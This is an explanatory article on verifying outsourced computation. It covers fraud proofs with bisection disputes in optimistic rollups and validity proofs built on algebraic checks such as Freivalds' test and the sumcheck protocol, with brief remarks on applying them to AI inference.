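# Fraud proofs and validity proofs: two ways to check a computation someone else ran

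## The problem of relying on someone else's computation

Fraud proofs and validity proofs are two ways to check a computation someone else ran. Both are for a party that needs the result but lacks the computing power to reproduce it and has no reason to trust whoever supplied it. With fraud proofs, which engineers call the *optimistic* method, that party accepts a result by default and reverses it if a challenger shows within a set time that it is wrong. With validity proofs, every result must come with a short cryptographic proof that it is correct. Blockchains called rollups have used both methods for several years, and researchers and companies are now applying them to artificial intelligence.

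The problem is older than blockchains. Walfish and Blumberg (2015), in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, give the example of a graduate student with genome data to analyse, who can rent a hundred computers for twelve hours for less than $200. She sends off her program and data and gets back a file of results, which looks the same to her whether the machines ran the program to the end, ran it on corrupted data, or skipped most of the work. Misconfigured software or faulty hardware can spoil a result by accident. Chung, Kalai and Vadhan (2010), in *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, point out that a provider also has a motive to cheat if the client is unlikely to notice, because it saves money by returning a wrong answer that takes less work. Setty, Blumberg and Walfish (2011) noted in *Toward practical and unconditional verification of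 remote computations* that even people who donate their computers' spare time to science sometimes return wrong answers.

The student has some older remedies. She could send the same job to several providers and compare the answers, but data centres often run identical hardware and software, so the copies may fail in the same way, and providers who collude can agree on a false answer. She could recompute a small random sample of the results herself, which works against a provider who errs often. If 100 of 1,000 results are wrong, checking ten finds at least one error about 65% of the time, but if only one is wrong, the chance drops to 1%. Or she could insist on special hardware that signs a statement of what it ran, but then she has to trust the hardware.

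### Prover, verifier and what a check must achieve

In this example the student is the *verifier*, the party that decides whether to accept the result. The rental company is the *prover*, the party that ran the computation and must convince others that the result is right. The verifier usually has far less computing power than the prover. In Walfish and Blumberg's formulation, the verifier sends a program *p* and an input *x*, and the prover returns an output *y*. If *y* = *p*(*x*), a correct prover should be able to convince the verifier. Otherwise the verifier should reject *y* with high probability, whatever the prover does. If the verifier could run the program herself, checking the result must also take less work than running it.

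Theorists want checking a computation to take far less work than running it. For a computation of *T* steps on an input of length *n*, Chung and colleagues want the verifier's work to grow as a polynomial in *n* and the logarithm of *T*, while the prover's work may grow as a polynomial in *T* itself. Going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the logarithm, so the verifier's work rises by a modest factor while the prover's rises enormously.

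A check has *soundness* if the verifier rejects false claims, except with a small stated probability. Chung and colleagues start from a scheme simple enough to work out that probability by hand. The verifier wants *F*(*x*). Beforehand, she draws a second input *r* from the same source as *x* and computes *F*(*r*) herself. She then sends the prover both inputs in random order and accepts the answer for *x* only if the answer for *r* matches her own. To pass off a false answer for *x*, the prover has to guess which input is *x*, so he succeeds at most half the time.

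A one-half chance of catching a cheating prover is a poor guarantee, and the paper improves it by repetition. The verifier sends many copies of *x* mixed with many decoys, all encrypted in a way that lets the prover compute on them without reading them. To cheat, the prover must falsify every copy of *x* consistently and answer every decoy correctly. With ten copies and ten decoys, it has to guess which ten of the twenty are copies, and only one of the 184,756 possible choices is right. The verifier must compute the decoys' answers in advance, and the method assumes that the prover lacks the computing power to break the encryption and identify the decoys. Many practical systems also have soundness that holds only against provers with bounded computing power.

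Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier who rejects everything never accepts a false result. A usable system also needs *liveness*, meaning that it keeps accepting correct results. Its users also need to know when they can act on a result. *Finality* is the point after which nobody can reverse a result under the system's rules. A system that pays out money based on a computation should wait until the result is final, because it may be unable to recover the money.

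### Commitments and Merkle trees

A weak verifier often cannot even store the data that a computation reads and writes. It can instead store a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of the data. When the prover later reveals parts of the data, the verifier can check them against the fingerprint. The fingerprint is usually computed with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string (32 bytes on Ethereum). Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output, so the prover cannot feasibly change the data without changing the fingerprint.

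A *Merkle tree* applies the hash function in layers. Take four accounts, with H standing for the hash function:

```
                    root = H(h12, h34)
                   /                  \
        h12 = H(h1, h2)            h34 = H(h3, h4)
         /          \               /          \
  h1 = H(Ana 50) h2 = H(Ben 20) h3 = H(Cai 70) h4 = H(Dee 10)
```

The verifier keeps only the root. To prove that Cai has 70, the prover sends the entry "Cai 70" together with two hashes, h4 and h12. The verifier hashes the entry to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the stored root. The hash function makes it infeasible for a prover who claimed "Cai 700" to find other values that lead to the same root. The two hashes sent with the entry are called a *Merkle proof*. The number of hashes needed grows slowly with the number of accounts, so a tree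 of 1,048,576 accounts needs only twenty.

The verifier can use the same two hashes to compute the new root after Cai's balance changes. If the balance falls to 60, the verifier hashes "Cai 60" in place of the old entry and repeats the steps, without seeing the other three balances.

### Rollups and state roots

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers, called nodes, keep in agreement without a central operator. On Ethereum, transactions can also run programs, called smart contracts, that hold and move money. Writing for the Ethereum Foundation, von Daniels (2026) explains in *EIP-8025* that every full node checks each block by re-running every transaction in it, and that the computation required rises in proportion to the block's *gas*, Ethereum's unit of computational work.

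A cap on the gas in each block therefore limits the whole network. An online handbook, eth-act's *Problems Addressed by zkEVMs*, puts the resulting capacity at about 15 to 20 transactions a second. Donno (2023) points out in *Optimistic and Validity Rollups* that if the cap were raised, every full node would need stronger hardware, and the network would become more centralised because fewer people could afford to join. Developers still want to raise the cap, but progress is slow. Chowdhary (2026), in *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim*, reported in October that they had postponed a trial of a 200-million-gas cap on a test network, with no date set for the main chain.

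A *rollup* avoids the bottleneck by executing transactions elsewhere and reporting the results to a base chain such as Ethereum, which checks them by fraud proof or validity proof. According to Finematics' *Rollups* (2021), the name refers to how the operator compresses many transactions and rolls them up into a single batch. The rollup's *state* consists of all its account balances, contract code and stored data. According to Ethereum's documentation, in *Optimistic Rollups*, the operator arranges this state as a Merkle tree. A contract on the base chain stores the latest root of that tree, called the *state root*.

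*An Incomplete Guide to Rollups* (2021), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, describes how a rollup updates its state. The operator submits a batch containing the compressed transactions, the old state root and the new one. If the old root matches the one the contract has stored, the contract replaces it with the new root. This uses less gas because Ethereum records the transaction data without executing the transactions. In January 2021, a block could use up to 12.5 million gas, enough for about 595 plain transfers at 21,000 gas each. A rollup transfer took up 12 bytes at 16 gas a byte. With 500,000 gas set aside to check a validity proof, the same block could carry 62,500 rollup transfers, about 105 times as many. Buterin conceded that a real block would almost never contain only a single batch.

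Comparing the old roots doesn't check the new one. An operator could submit the root of a state in which he owns every coin on the rollup, and a contract that made no further check would store it. This is the student's problem again, with the operator as prover and the contract as verifier. The contract is a weak verifier because thousands of nodes repeat each step it takes, which makes even a little computation expensive.

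### The two designs

In an optimistic rollup, the contract stores the new state root immediately and opens a *challenge window*, typically about seven days long. Anyone can re-run the batch from the published data, and whoever gets a different root can submit a *fraud proof* (some projects call it a fault proof), which is evidence, produced only after a challenge, that the claimed result is wrong. The two sides can first narrow their disagreement to one small step by a procedure called bisection, so the contract does not have to re-run the whole batch. If the challenge succeeds, the contract discards the false root and the operator loses a deposit it put down in advance. If the window closes without a successful challenge, the root is final. The design needs at least one honest party that checks the batches and can get its challenge onto the base chain in time.

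In a validity rollup, the operator attaches a *validity proof* to each batch. This is a short cryptographic proof that running the stated program on the old state and the batch gives the new state root. The contract checks the proof before it stores the root and rejects the batch if the check fails. There is no dispute procedure, and nobody has to watch for false roots. Users can withdraw their money as soon as the contract accepts the proof. The operator, however, needs much more computation to produce a proof than to run the batch. Most of the industry calls this a "ZK rollup", after zero-knowledge proofs, which can hide the details of a computation from whoever checks it. A rollup doesn't need to hide these details to prove that the computation is correct.

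### One right answer, which may be a bad one

Both designs require a computation to have exactly one correct result, because they test the claimed result against it. Before the prover starts, the parties must have agreed on a program and its inputs, and every correct run of that program on those inputs must produce the same output. Walfish and Blumberg require the verifier to know the program, the input or at least a fingerprint of it, and the claimed output. Rollups meet these requirements. The program is a published set of rules for processing transactions, and the inputs are the old state and a batch whose order the base chain has fixed. The arithmetic uses whole numbers, so two honest nodes compute exactly the same root.

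If two honest computers could get different roots from the same batch, a challenger could bring evidence against an operator who had done nothing wrong. *An Incomplete Guide to Rollups* assumes that nobody can construct a fraud proof against a correct batch, and an optimistic system would lose that guarantee. A validity proof ties one exact output to one exact program and input, so an honest prover whose machine rounded a number differently would be unable to prove its answer, however reasonable that answer was. Some sources of variation are easy to remove. A program that draws random numbers can take the seed as an input, and one that consults a clock or a website can take the recorded reading. Variation is harder to remove from AI models because different machines can round the same floating-point arithmetic differently.

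These methods can establish only that the prover ran the stated program correctly, not that it was a good program to run. If the student's genome software has a bug that makes it skip a chromosome, an honest provider will return the flawed result, which will survive any challenge and pass any proof check. On a rollup, a thief who exploits a badly written lending contract makes a valid transaction. The correct state root therefore includes the theft, and an operator who submitted any other root would be committing fraud. Similarly, a proof that a particular language model produced a particular reply does not show that the reply is true.

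### From theory to deployment

Complexity theorists and cryptographers worked on the problem long before their answers were usable. Chung and colleagues trace the relevant proof systems back to 1985, and in 1991 Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy described a single reliable PC monitoring a "herd of supercomputers", though Walfish and Blumberg estimate that the proofs of that era would have taken thousands of years to generate and check. Better protocols appeared from about 2007, and working systems existed by 2015, though Walfish and Blumberg judged none of them practical enough yet to attract venture capital. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum instead have the client hire several servers, which guarantees that the client finds the correct answer if at least one server is honest. Optimistic rollups rely on the same assumption, and *Refereed Delegation of Computation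 Using Smart Contracts* made a smart contract the referee. A vendor's glossary, Spark's *Fraud Proof*, dates the paper that formalised fraud proofs for blockchains, by Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin, to 2018, and Donno dates the first optimistic rollup design to 2019. Work on verifying AI workloads came later; Spark's *Verifiable Computation* cites ZIP, a protocol published in 2025 for proving AI inference (the running of a trained model).

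Most of the operating experience with either design comes from rollups. Rollups of both kinds do the same job on the same base chain, so their delays and costs can be compared, and they leave a public record. They also hold enough money to attract attackers. L2BEAT, a site that tracks these systems, counted $33.95 billion in rollups on 13 July 2026. That sum overstates what a false state root could release directly, because it includes tokens issued on the rollups themselves or brought in by other routes. Of the $17.39 billion on Arbitrum One, the largest rollup, $2.98 billion had come in through its own bridge from Ethereum. Arbitrum One and Base, the second largest, held about 85% of the total, while Starknet, a validity rollup, held $396 million.

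## How a fraud proof settles a disputed computation

The two sides of a dispute do nearly all the work. Once they have narrowed their disagreement to one step of the program, the contract on the base chain runs that step itself and rules against the side that got it wrong.

### The claim and the challenge

The procedure treats a computation as a long chain of small steps. The machine's state is everything in its memory and registers, and each instruction turns one state into the next. The list of states from start to finish is the *execution trace*. Both sides start from the same state and apply the same instructions, so only one trace is correct. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, build a Merkle tree over the machine's whole state and use the root as the *state hash*, so 32 bytes can represent a state of any size. A program that finishes early stays in its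 final state for the remaining steps, so the parties can treat every run as having the same length.

The prover first posts the hash of the final state as its result. In newer protocols it also posts a commitment to the whole trace. Anyone can then run the same program from the same starting state and compare hashes. If nobody gets a different hash, the referee accepts the result when the challenge window closes, without having run any of the program. Otherwise a challenger posts the hash it got and puts down a deposit, as the prover did, so that a false claim costs either side money.

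The referee now knows that the two sides agree on the first state and disagree on the last. As van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2014) point out in *VerSum*, some step must therefore start from a state they agree on and end in a state they disagree on.

### Finding the disputed step

The two sides find that step by bisection. Take a trace of 2^40 (1,099,511,627,776) steps in which the prover's machine made its first error at step 700 billion. In the first round, both sides post the hash of their state at the halfway point, after 549,755,813,888 steps. The hashes match because nothing has gone wrong yet, so the first error is in the second half. In the next round, they post the hashes of their states at the three-quarter mark, after 824,633,720,832 steps. These hashes differ, which rules out the last quarter. After forty rounds, a single step is left. The two sides agree on the state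 after step 699,999,999,999 and disagree on the state after step 700,000,000,000. Each side has posted forty hashes, or 1,280 bytes, and the referee has only compared them in pairs.

Only one side needs to post the hashes. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes Arbitrum's original dispute procedure, in which the party defending a claim posts the midpoint hash. This splits the claim into two smaller ones, one about the steps up to the midpoint and one about the steps after it. The challenger names the half it disputes, and the defender then splits that half in the same way.

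Every round takes at least one transaction and some waiting, so it can help to use fewer rounds by cutting the disputed stretch into more pieces. With 32 pieces, the defender posts 31 hashes at evenly spaced points, and the challenger names the first piece whose end state it disputes. Since 32^8 = 2^40, eight rounds are enough to narrow 2^40 steps down to one.

| Rounds completed | Steps in dispute, halving each time | Steps in dispute, cutting into 32 |
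|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,099,511,627,776 | 1,099,511,627,776 |
| 1 | 549,755,813,888 | 34,359,738,368 |
| 2 | 274,877,906,944 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 4 | 68,719,476,736 | 1,048,576 |
| 8 | 4,294,967,296 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | |
| 40 | 1 | |

The shorter search requires the defender to post more data, 248 hashes instead of 40. Arbitrum saved further time by having the parties swap roles. A challenger who named a piece also had to post its own hashes for points within that piece, which the other side then challenged. Because every message contained a new split, the parties needed half as many messages.

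BoLD, the protocol that replaced this procedure, went live on Ethereum on 12 February 2025. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), an honest party in a BoLD challenge has to post at most about 60 transactions, each using about 500,000 gas. Sixty such transactions would use about 30 million gas, the limit for one Ethereum block at the time.

A party that expects to lose might stop answering. Arbitrum's original procedure dealt with this by giving each side a clock that ran only during its turn, as in chess, and a side that ran out of time lost the dispute.

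### Running one step

At this point the referee has the hash of the last agreed state and one side's claim about the next state, but not the contents of the machine's memory. A single instruction touches only a few words of that memory, so the side making the claim can supply those words with Merkle proofs. Nehab and Teixeira call the list of these words and their proofs an *access log*. Each entry gives an address, the value stored there, the sibling hashes that connect the value to the root, and whether the machine read or overwrote the value.

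Suppose the disputed instruction adds two numbers. The referee works through the instruction using its own implementation of the machine. It reads the program counter to find the instruction, then reads the instruction and the two numbers. It adds them, writes the sum to memory, and advances the program counter. For each read, it checks that the log entry has the address the instruction calls for, and that the value and its sibling hashes produce the current root. For each write, it checks the old value in the same way, replaces it with the new value and recomputes the root, as the verifier did when Cai's balance changed. The side that supplied the log wins if every check passes and the final root matches the claimed one. Otherwise it loses.

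This example has four reads and two writes. In a memory of 2^30 words, each Merkle proof contains 30 hashes, so the log contains 180 hashes, or a little under six kilobytes. The referee evaluates the hash function about 250 times. These evaluations and the earlier rounds of bisection are enough to settle a dispute over more than a trillion steps.

The contract must be able to execute any instruction on which a dispute might end, so designers choose a simple machine. Donno describes how Optimism's fault proof system, Cannon, uses MIPS, a processor design with a small set of instructions. Its developers took geth, a program for running an Ethereum node, removed the parts they didn't need, and compiled the rest into MIPS instructions. A contract on Ethereum can run any one of these instructions. Some of the data the program uses, such as the headers of earlier blocks, is not in the machine's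 memory. A component called the preimage oracle supplies this data when given its hash.

A step can be a function call or return instead of a processor instruction. In VerSum, the servers record each function call a program makes and each value a function returns. A client finds the longest stretch of records on which two servers agree, then works out the next record by running the innermost unfinished function. It need not repeat the calls this function has already made, because their results are in the agreed records. Researchers have also applied bisection to the operations of a neural network.

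### Why one honest party is enough

Suppose the prover has posted a false result and an honest challenger disputes it. The prover is claiming that a true starting state leads to a false final state. If the midpoint it posts is false, the first half of the run leads from a true state to a false one; if the midpoint is true, the second half does. The challenger has run the program, so it knows which half is wrong and picks it. The same reasoning applies to that half and to every shorter stretch after it, until the prover has to defend a single step from a true state to a false one. The prover can affect which step this is by its choice of midpoints, but it cannot produce an access log for any such step that the referee will accept, so it loses the dispute.

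If the prover is honest and the challenger is not, every midpoint the prover posts is correct. Whichever pieces the challenger picks, the dispute narrows to a step the machine really took, and the prover can supply the log of that step.

A dishonest party can post hashes that depart from the correct trace, return to it and depart again. Bisection may then miss the first incorrect step and end at a later one. The ruling is still correct, because an honest party agrees only to correct states, and only one state can follow from a correct state.

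This argument assumes that nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash. A prover who could might construct an access log that contained a false memory value but still led to the agreed root, and so win a dispute over a false step. The honest party must also get its messages to the referee before its clock runs out.

The argument requires at least one honest party. If nobody checks the result, nobody challenges it, and the referee accepts a false result without running a single step. A false result can also survive a dispute if the prover and challenger are working together. For example, both can post the same false midpoint, which moves the dispute into the second half. The prover then takes steps that follow correctly from that midpoint, while the challenger makes a deliberate mistake. The referee correctly rules for the prover on the disputed step, and the false result is accepted.

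Alvarez and colleagues note that when two corrupt parties dispute a result, the one that posted the correct answer may lose. Winning a dispute therefore does not prove that the winner's result is correct. Nehab and Teixeira describe the procedure as a way for an honest party to disprove a competing claim.

### The theory of refereed delegation

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published this procedure in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), years before the first rollups. They were thinking of cloud computing, where the client itself referees between the servers it has hired. A longer version, *Refereed delegation of computation*, followed in 2013.

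Their main theorem covers any efficiently computable function, meaning one that a computer can evaluate in time polynomial in the length of the input. Given any collision-resistant family of hash functions, there is a protocol with logarithmically many rounds that guarantees the client the correct answer, as long as at least one server is honest. The client does not need to know which server is honest, and the honest servers do not need to be a majority. If nine servers collude on the same wrong answer and one gives the right answer, the client still gets the right one.

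The guarantee is computational, meaning it holds only against servers that lack the computing power to find hash collisions. The protocol also needs a fixed, deterministic program and an input that the verifier can read in full. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) point out that the protocol therefore cannot directly settle, for example, which of two black-box AI models is more accurate when the range of possible inputs is enormous.

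The referee's work grows only with the logarithms of the computation's length and memory size. For a run of *t* steps on a machine with *s* words of memory, Nehab and Teixeira put the referee's effort in a two-party dispute at O(*k* log *t* + *k* log *s*), where *k* reflects the size of the hashes. The *k* log *t* term comes from the rounds of bisection, because doubling the length of the run adds one round. The *k* log *s* term comes from the Merkle proofs for the final step, each of which gains one hash when the memory doubles.

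The two parties do far more work. Each has to run the whole program and hash its final state, which takes O(*t* + *ks*) work. In a dispute this rises to O(*t* + *ks* log *t*), because they may have to hash an entire state in every round.

*Refereed Learning* traces the idea of a weak verifier questioning two competing provers to work by Feige and others in 1988 and 1997. According to Nehab and Teixeira, the original algorithm needed only a logarithmic number of exchanges, but the referee had to have a private channel to each party. Collision-resistant hash functions removed that requirement, so a public blockchain could serve as the referee. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum also showed that the method could handle ordinary software by building Quin, a prototype for Windows programs. They tested it on commercial cloud servers and judged it practical for both the servers and the client.

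Teutsch and Reitwießner brought the theory to blockchains with Truebit, a design they published in 2017. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) lists Truebit and the first Arbitrum design, from 2018, among the systems in which a blockchain settles disputes between outside parties.

### When many parties take part

A client who hires five servers knows how many answers to expect, but on a public blockchain anyone can post a claim, and one attacker can post claims under thousands of names (a Sybil attack). Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed two ways to handle more than two parties. The referee can eliminate one dishonest party at a time, or have every party dispute every conflicting claim at once. In a large Sybil attack, eliminating parties one by one could take indefinitely long, and running all the disputes at once could exhaust the honest party's resources.

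When the parties have committed only to a final state, it is dangerous to let claims eliminate each other, even though this would help remove false ones. An attacker can post the correct result under one name, dispute it under another, and deliberately lose the defense by giving wrong midpoints. If the referee then rejected the result along with the party that defended it, the correct answer would be eliminated. In Arbitrum's original protocol, each honest party therefore had to post and defend its own copy of the correct claim rather than rely on someone else's.

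Nehab and Teixeira solved this problem by making each party commit to its entire trace at the outset. The commitment is the root of a Merkle tree whose leaves are the state hashes after every step. A party that posts a midpoint hash must also prove that the hash is at the right position in the tree. Each question then has only one acceptable answer, so a party that has posted the correct commitment can no longer defend it with a wrong hash. It can still stop responding, but anyone else who has run the program can make the next move in its place. Nehab and colleagues write that such commitments "reveal lies instead of just liars". BoLD also uses them, so honest parties can act as a team without coordinating or trusting each other.

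To commit to the entire trace of a run of 2^40 steps, a party would have to compute more than a trillion state hashes before making a claim. Protocols avoid this by working in stages. The parties might first commit to the state after every 2^20 steps (about a million), which takes 2^20 hashes. Bisection over these finds one disputed stretch of 2^20 steps, and only then do the parties commit to every state within it. In total, each side computes about two million hashes. For a run of 2^55 steps, Alvarez and colleagues found that three such stages brought the computation down to a reasonable amount.

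An honest party facing many false claims has to defeat them all or wait for them to eliminate each other. Nehab and Teixeira arrange the claims in a knockout tournament, so a correct claim facing eight false ones has to win at most four matches, one after another. In BoLD, the disputes run concurrently, which bounds the delay, but the honest side's transaction costs can grow in proportion to the number of false claims.

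### Settling a dispute in a single round

Bisection is *interactive*, meaning that the parties take turns and each move depends on the one before. Some fraud proofs avoid this exchange. The simplest method, which Nehab and Teixeira attribute to an earlier version of Optimism, is for the base chain to re-run the whole disputed computation. A challenger then needs to act only once, and there are no clocks or midpoints. But the base chain's work grows in proportion to the length of the computation, so the rollup is limited to computations that the base chain could re-run itself. Even at one unit of gas per step, a run of 2^40 steps would fill more than 36,000 blocks of 30 million gas. Some newer designs replace all or the last part of the exchange with a cryptographic proof.

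*Refereed delegation of computation* also contains a one-round protocol for a narrower class of computations, called log-space uniform NC circuits. These are, roughly, computations that many processors could finish very quickly in parallel. The protocol still needs one honest server, but it does not depend on a hash function, and its guarantee holds however much computing power the dishonest servers have. At the time, every known one-round protocol for a single server was secure only against a cheater with limited computing power.

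## How a validity proof makes a long computation quick to check

Because a validity proof involves no challenger to point out an incorrect step, the verifier needs a test that catches an error anywhere in the run and takes far less work than repeating the run. Such tests exist for algebraic claims, so a proof system first turns the claim that the program ran correctly into an algebraic one.

### Freivalds' check

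Rūsiņš Freivalds published one of the simplest of these tests in 1977. A prover receives two *n*-by-*n* matrices, *A* and *B*, and returns a matrix *C* that it claims is their product. The schoolbook method for this takes *n*³ multiplications. The verifier instead picks a random vector *r*, computes *Br*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes 3*n*² multiplications. For *n* = 10,000, that is 300 million instead of a trillion.

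Here is a small case in which the prover got one entry wrong:

```
A = | 1 2 |   B = | 5 6 |   AB = | 19 22 |   claimed C = | 19 22 |
    | 3 4 |       | 7 8 |        | 43 50 |               | 43 51 |
```

With *r* = (1, 3), the verifier finds that *Br* = (23, 31) and *A*(*Br*) = (85, 193). But *Cr* = (85, 196), so it rejects *C*. The second entries differ by 3 because the wrong entry in *C* is too large by 1 and the verifier multiplied it by 3, the second number in *r*. It would have missed the error only if that number had been 0.

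Proof systems do this arithmetic in a *finite field*. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime, and each result is replaced by its remainder after division by *p*. Numbers never grow too large to store, and nothing needs rounding. If the verifier draws every entry of *r* at random from the field, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*, however few of its entries are wrong. For a prime near 2^61, that is about 1 in 2.3 quintillion.

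Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, describes a version that shows why such checks are so reliable. The verifier draws a single random number *t* and uses the vector (1, *t*, *t*², ...). Multiplying a row of *C* by this vector evaluates, at *t*, the polynomial whose coefficients are the row's entries. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a wrong row gives the right value for at most *n* − 1 of the *p* possible choices of *t*. In the field of 11 elements, for example, the rows (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0) become 2 + *t* + *t*² and 2 + *t*, which agree only at *t* = 0 and differ at the other ten points, even though the rows differ in only one entry. A single error therefore changes the value at almost every point the verifier might choose, whereas the student who recomputed ten of her 1,000 results had only a 1% chance of finding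 a single wrong one.

The verifier must not reveal *r* until the prover has handed over *C*. A prover who knew that *r* would be (1, 3) could return (46, 49) as the second row. Since 46 + 3 × 49 = 193, the false matrix would pass.

### Writing the run as equations

Freivalds' check works only for matrix products. To check other programs, engineers describe a correct run with equations over a finite field. For example, a program might start with *x* = 3 and replace *x* with *x*² + 1 a million times. Its run is a list of values *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, which is correct if *x*₀ = 3 and each pair of neighbouring values satisfies *x*ᵢ₊₁ − *x*ᵢ² − 1 = 0. One more equation sets the last value equal to the claimed result.

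Programs that make choices need other kinds of equations. The equation *b*² = *b* has only the solutions 0 and 1, so it forces *b* to be a bit. "If *b* is 1 take *u*, otherwise take *v*" becomes *w* = *bu* + (1 − *b*)*v*. The equations can split numbers into bits to compare them, or to make a sum wrap around at 64 bits as it does in a processor. A single processor instruction may therefore need dozens of equations. Ethereum's 256-bit numbers don't fit into one element of a 61-bit field, so each has to be spread over several.

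The values that satisfy all the equations are the *witness*. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes proving as convincing the verifier that the prover knows a witness. A proof system's *front end* is the software that turns a program into equations, and its *back end* is the software that proves them. A perfect back end cannot make up for a missing equation. If an engineer forgot *b*² = *b*, a prover could set *b* to 7 and get *w* = 7*u* − 6*v*, which is neither of the permitted values.

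### Committing to the values

The prover runs the program, records the witness as a table of values, and commits to a polynomial that encodes the whole table before the verifier picks any random numbers. A Merkle root of the values would also stop the prover from changing them, but a verifier that opened a few positions and tested the equations there would almost certainly miss a single false equation among a million.

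If the table contains only the values 1, 2, 1 and 4, at positions numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11 in binary, the polynomial *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + *y* + 2*xy* matches it, since *f*(0, 0) = 1, *f*(0, 1) = 2, *f*(1, 0) = 1 and *f*(1, 1) = 4. Thaler proves that for every table of 2^*v* values, exactly one polynomial in *v* variables matches the table and raises no variable above the first power. A table of 2^30 values, about a billion, needs 30 variables.

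The polynomial also has values at points outside the table, such as (3, 6). Changing any table entry changes the values at nearly all of these points. A *polynomial commitment* is a short fingerprint of the whole polynomial. The prover can later reveal the polynomial's value at any point the verifier chooses, with evidence that the value is right.

### The sumcheck protocol

The verifier can now merge the equations into one. It draws a few random numbers, derives a weight for each equation from them, and asks the prover to show that the weighted sum of the left-hand sides is zero. If every equation holds, the sum is zero whatever the weights, but if even one fails, the sum is nonzero for almost every choice of weights, for the same reason that Freivalds' check works. However, the sum has a term for every equation, and the verifier has not seen the values in it.

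Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan solved this problem with the *sumcheck protocol*, which lets a verifier check an enormous sum while computing hardly any of it. The small table illustrates the method, with arithmetic done in the field of 11 elements. The prover claims that the four values of *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + *y* + 2*xy* add up to 8.

In the first round, the prover sums over *y* only and keeps *x* as a variable. It sends the polynomial *f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1) = 3 + 2*x*. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, and they do, since 3 + 5 = 8. It then picks a random *x*, say 3, where the polynomial equals 9. This reduces the claim about four values to a claim about two, that *f*(3, 0) + *f*(3, 1) = 9.

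In the second round, the prover sends *f*(3, *y*) = 1 + 7*y*. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 8, which add up to 9 as required. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 6, where the polynomial equals 43, or 10 in this field. The only claim left to check is that *f*(3, 6) = 10. The verifier asks the prover to open its commitment at (3, 6), gets 10, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims a total of 9. If it sends the true polynomial 3 + 2*x*, the verifier sees that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 8 and rejects. To pass this check, the prover needs a false polynomial whose values add up to 9, such as 3 + 3*x*. At *x* = 3 this equals 12, or 1 in this field, while the true polynomial equals 9. The prover must now defend the false claim that *f*(3, 0) + *f*(3, 1) = 1. It sends 1 + 10*y*, which equals 1 at *y* = 0 and 0 at *y* = 1. At *y* = 6 this polynomial equals 61, or 6, but the commitment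 opens to 10, so the verifier rejects. The cheating prover in a similar example in MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) also passes every check but the last.

This prover would have escaped only if the verifier had picked *x* = 0 or *y* = 0, where the false polynomials agree with the true ones. The chance of that is 21 in 121, or about 17%. In general, a false polynomial of degree *d* agrees with the true one at no more than *d* points, so the prover gets away with it in any one round with probability at most *d* divided by the size of the field. Over *v* rounds, the chance is at most

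*v* × *d* / (size of the field).

For the small example this gives 2/11, or about 18%. A realistic field is far larger. With 30 variables, degree 2 in each, and a field of about 2^61 elements, the bound is 60/2^61, or about 1 in 38 quadrillion.

A sum with 30 variables has more than a billion terms. To check it, the verifier receives 30 polynomials of three numbers each, or 720 bytes at eight bytes a number, plus one opening of the commitment. The prover must go through all the terms in the first round, but the number of terms halves each time the verifier fixes a variable, so the prover's total work is only a constant factor more than computing the sum.

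Shamir used sumcheck to show that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, but according to MIT's notes, his prover's running time could be exponential in the length of the computation. In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published a protocol, now called GKR, that applies sumcheck to a computation layer by layer, from the output back to the input. Its prover runs in polynomial time. For a sufficiently regular computation with *S* operations in *D* layers, the verifier's work grows with the length of the input plus *D* times a power of log *S*, so GKR suits computations with many operations in few layers.

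Many deployed systems use polynomials in one variable instead of sumcheck. They encode the left-hand sides of the equations as a polynomial that must be zero at a million known points. Such a polynomial is divisible by the simplest polynomial that is zero at those points, and the verifier tests the division at one random point.

### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

A contract on a blockchain cannot easily take part in thirty rounds of questions, and an interactive proof convinces only the verifier who chose the questions. With the *Fiat–Shamir transformation*, the prover computes each random number the verifier would have sent by hashing the statement being proved and every message the prover has sent so far. The prover puts all its messages into a single proof, and anyone can recompute the hashes and run the verifier's checks.

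The prover still cannot choose convenient questions, because it has to fix each message before it can learn the hash. If it changes the message, it gets a new and unpredictable question. The method works only when the verifier's messages are just random numbers and the verifier keeps no secrets, as in sumcheck.

The transformation lets a cheating prover try one message after another in private until the hash produces a question that lets a false proof pass, whereas in a conversation the verifier would see every failed attempt. An error probability of 2^-55 is then too high, since a well-funded attacker could make about 2^55 attempts. a16z crypto's *17 misconceptions about SNARKs (and why they hold us back)*, also by Thaler, recommends that forging a proof should take at least about 2^128 work. Designers can get there by drawing the random numbers from a larger field. With 2^128 elements,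 the sumcheck bound for 30 variables and degree 2 drops to about 2^-122.

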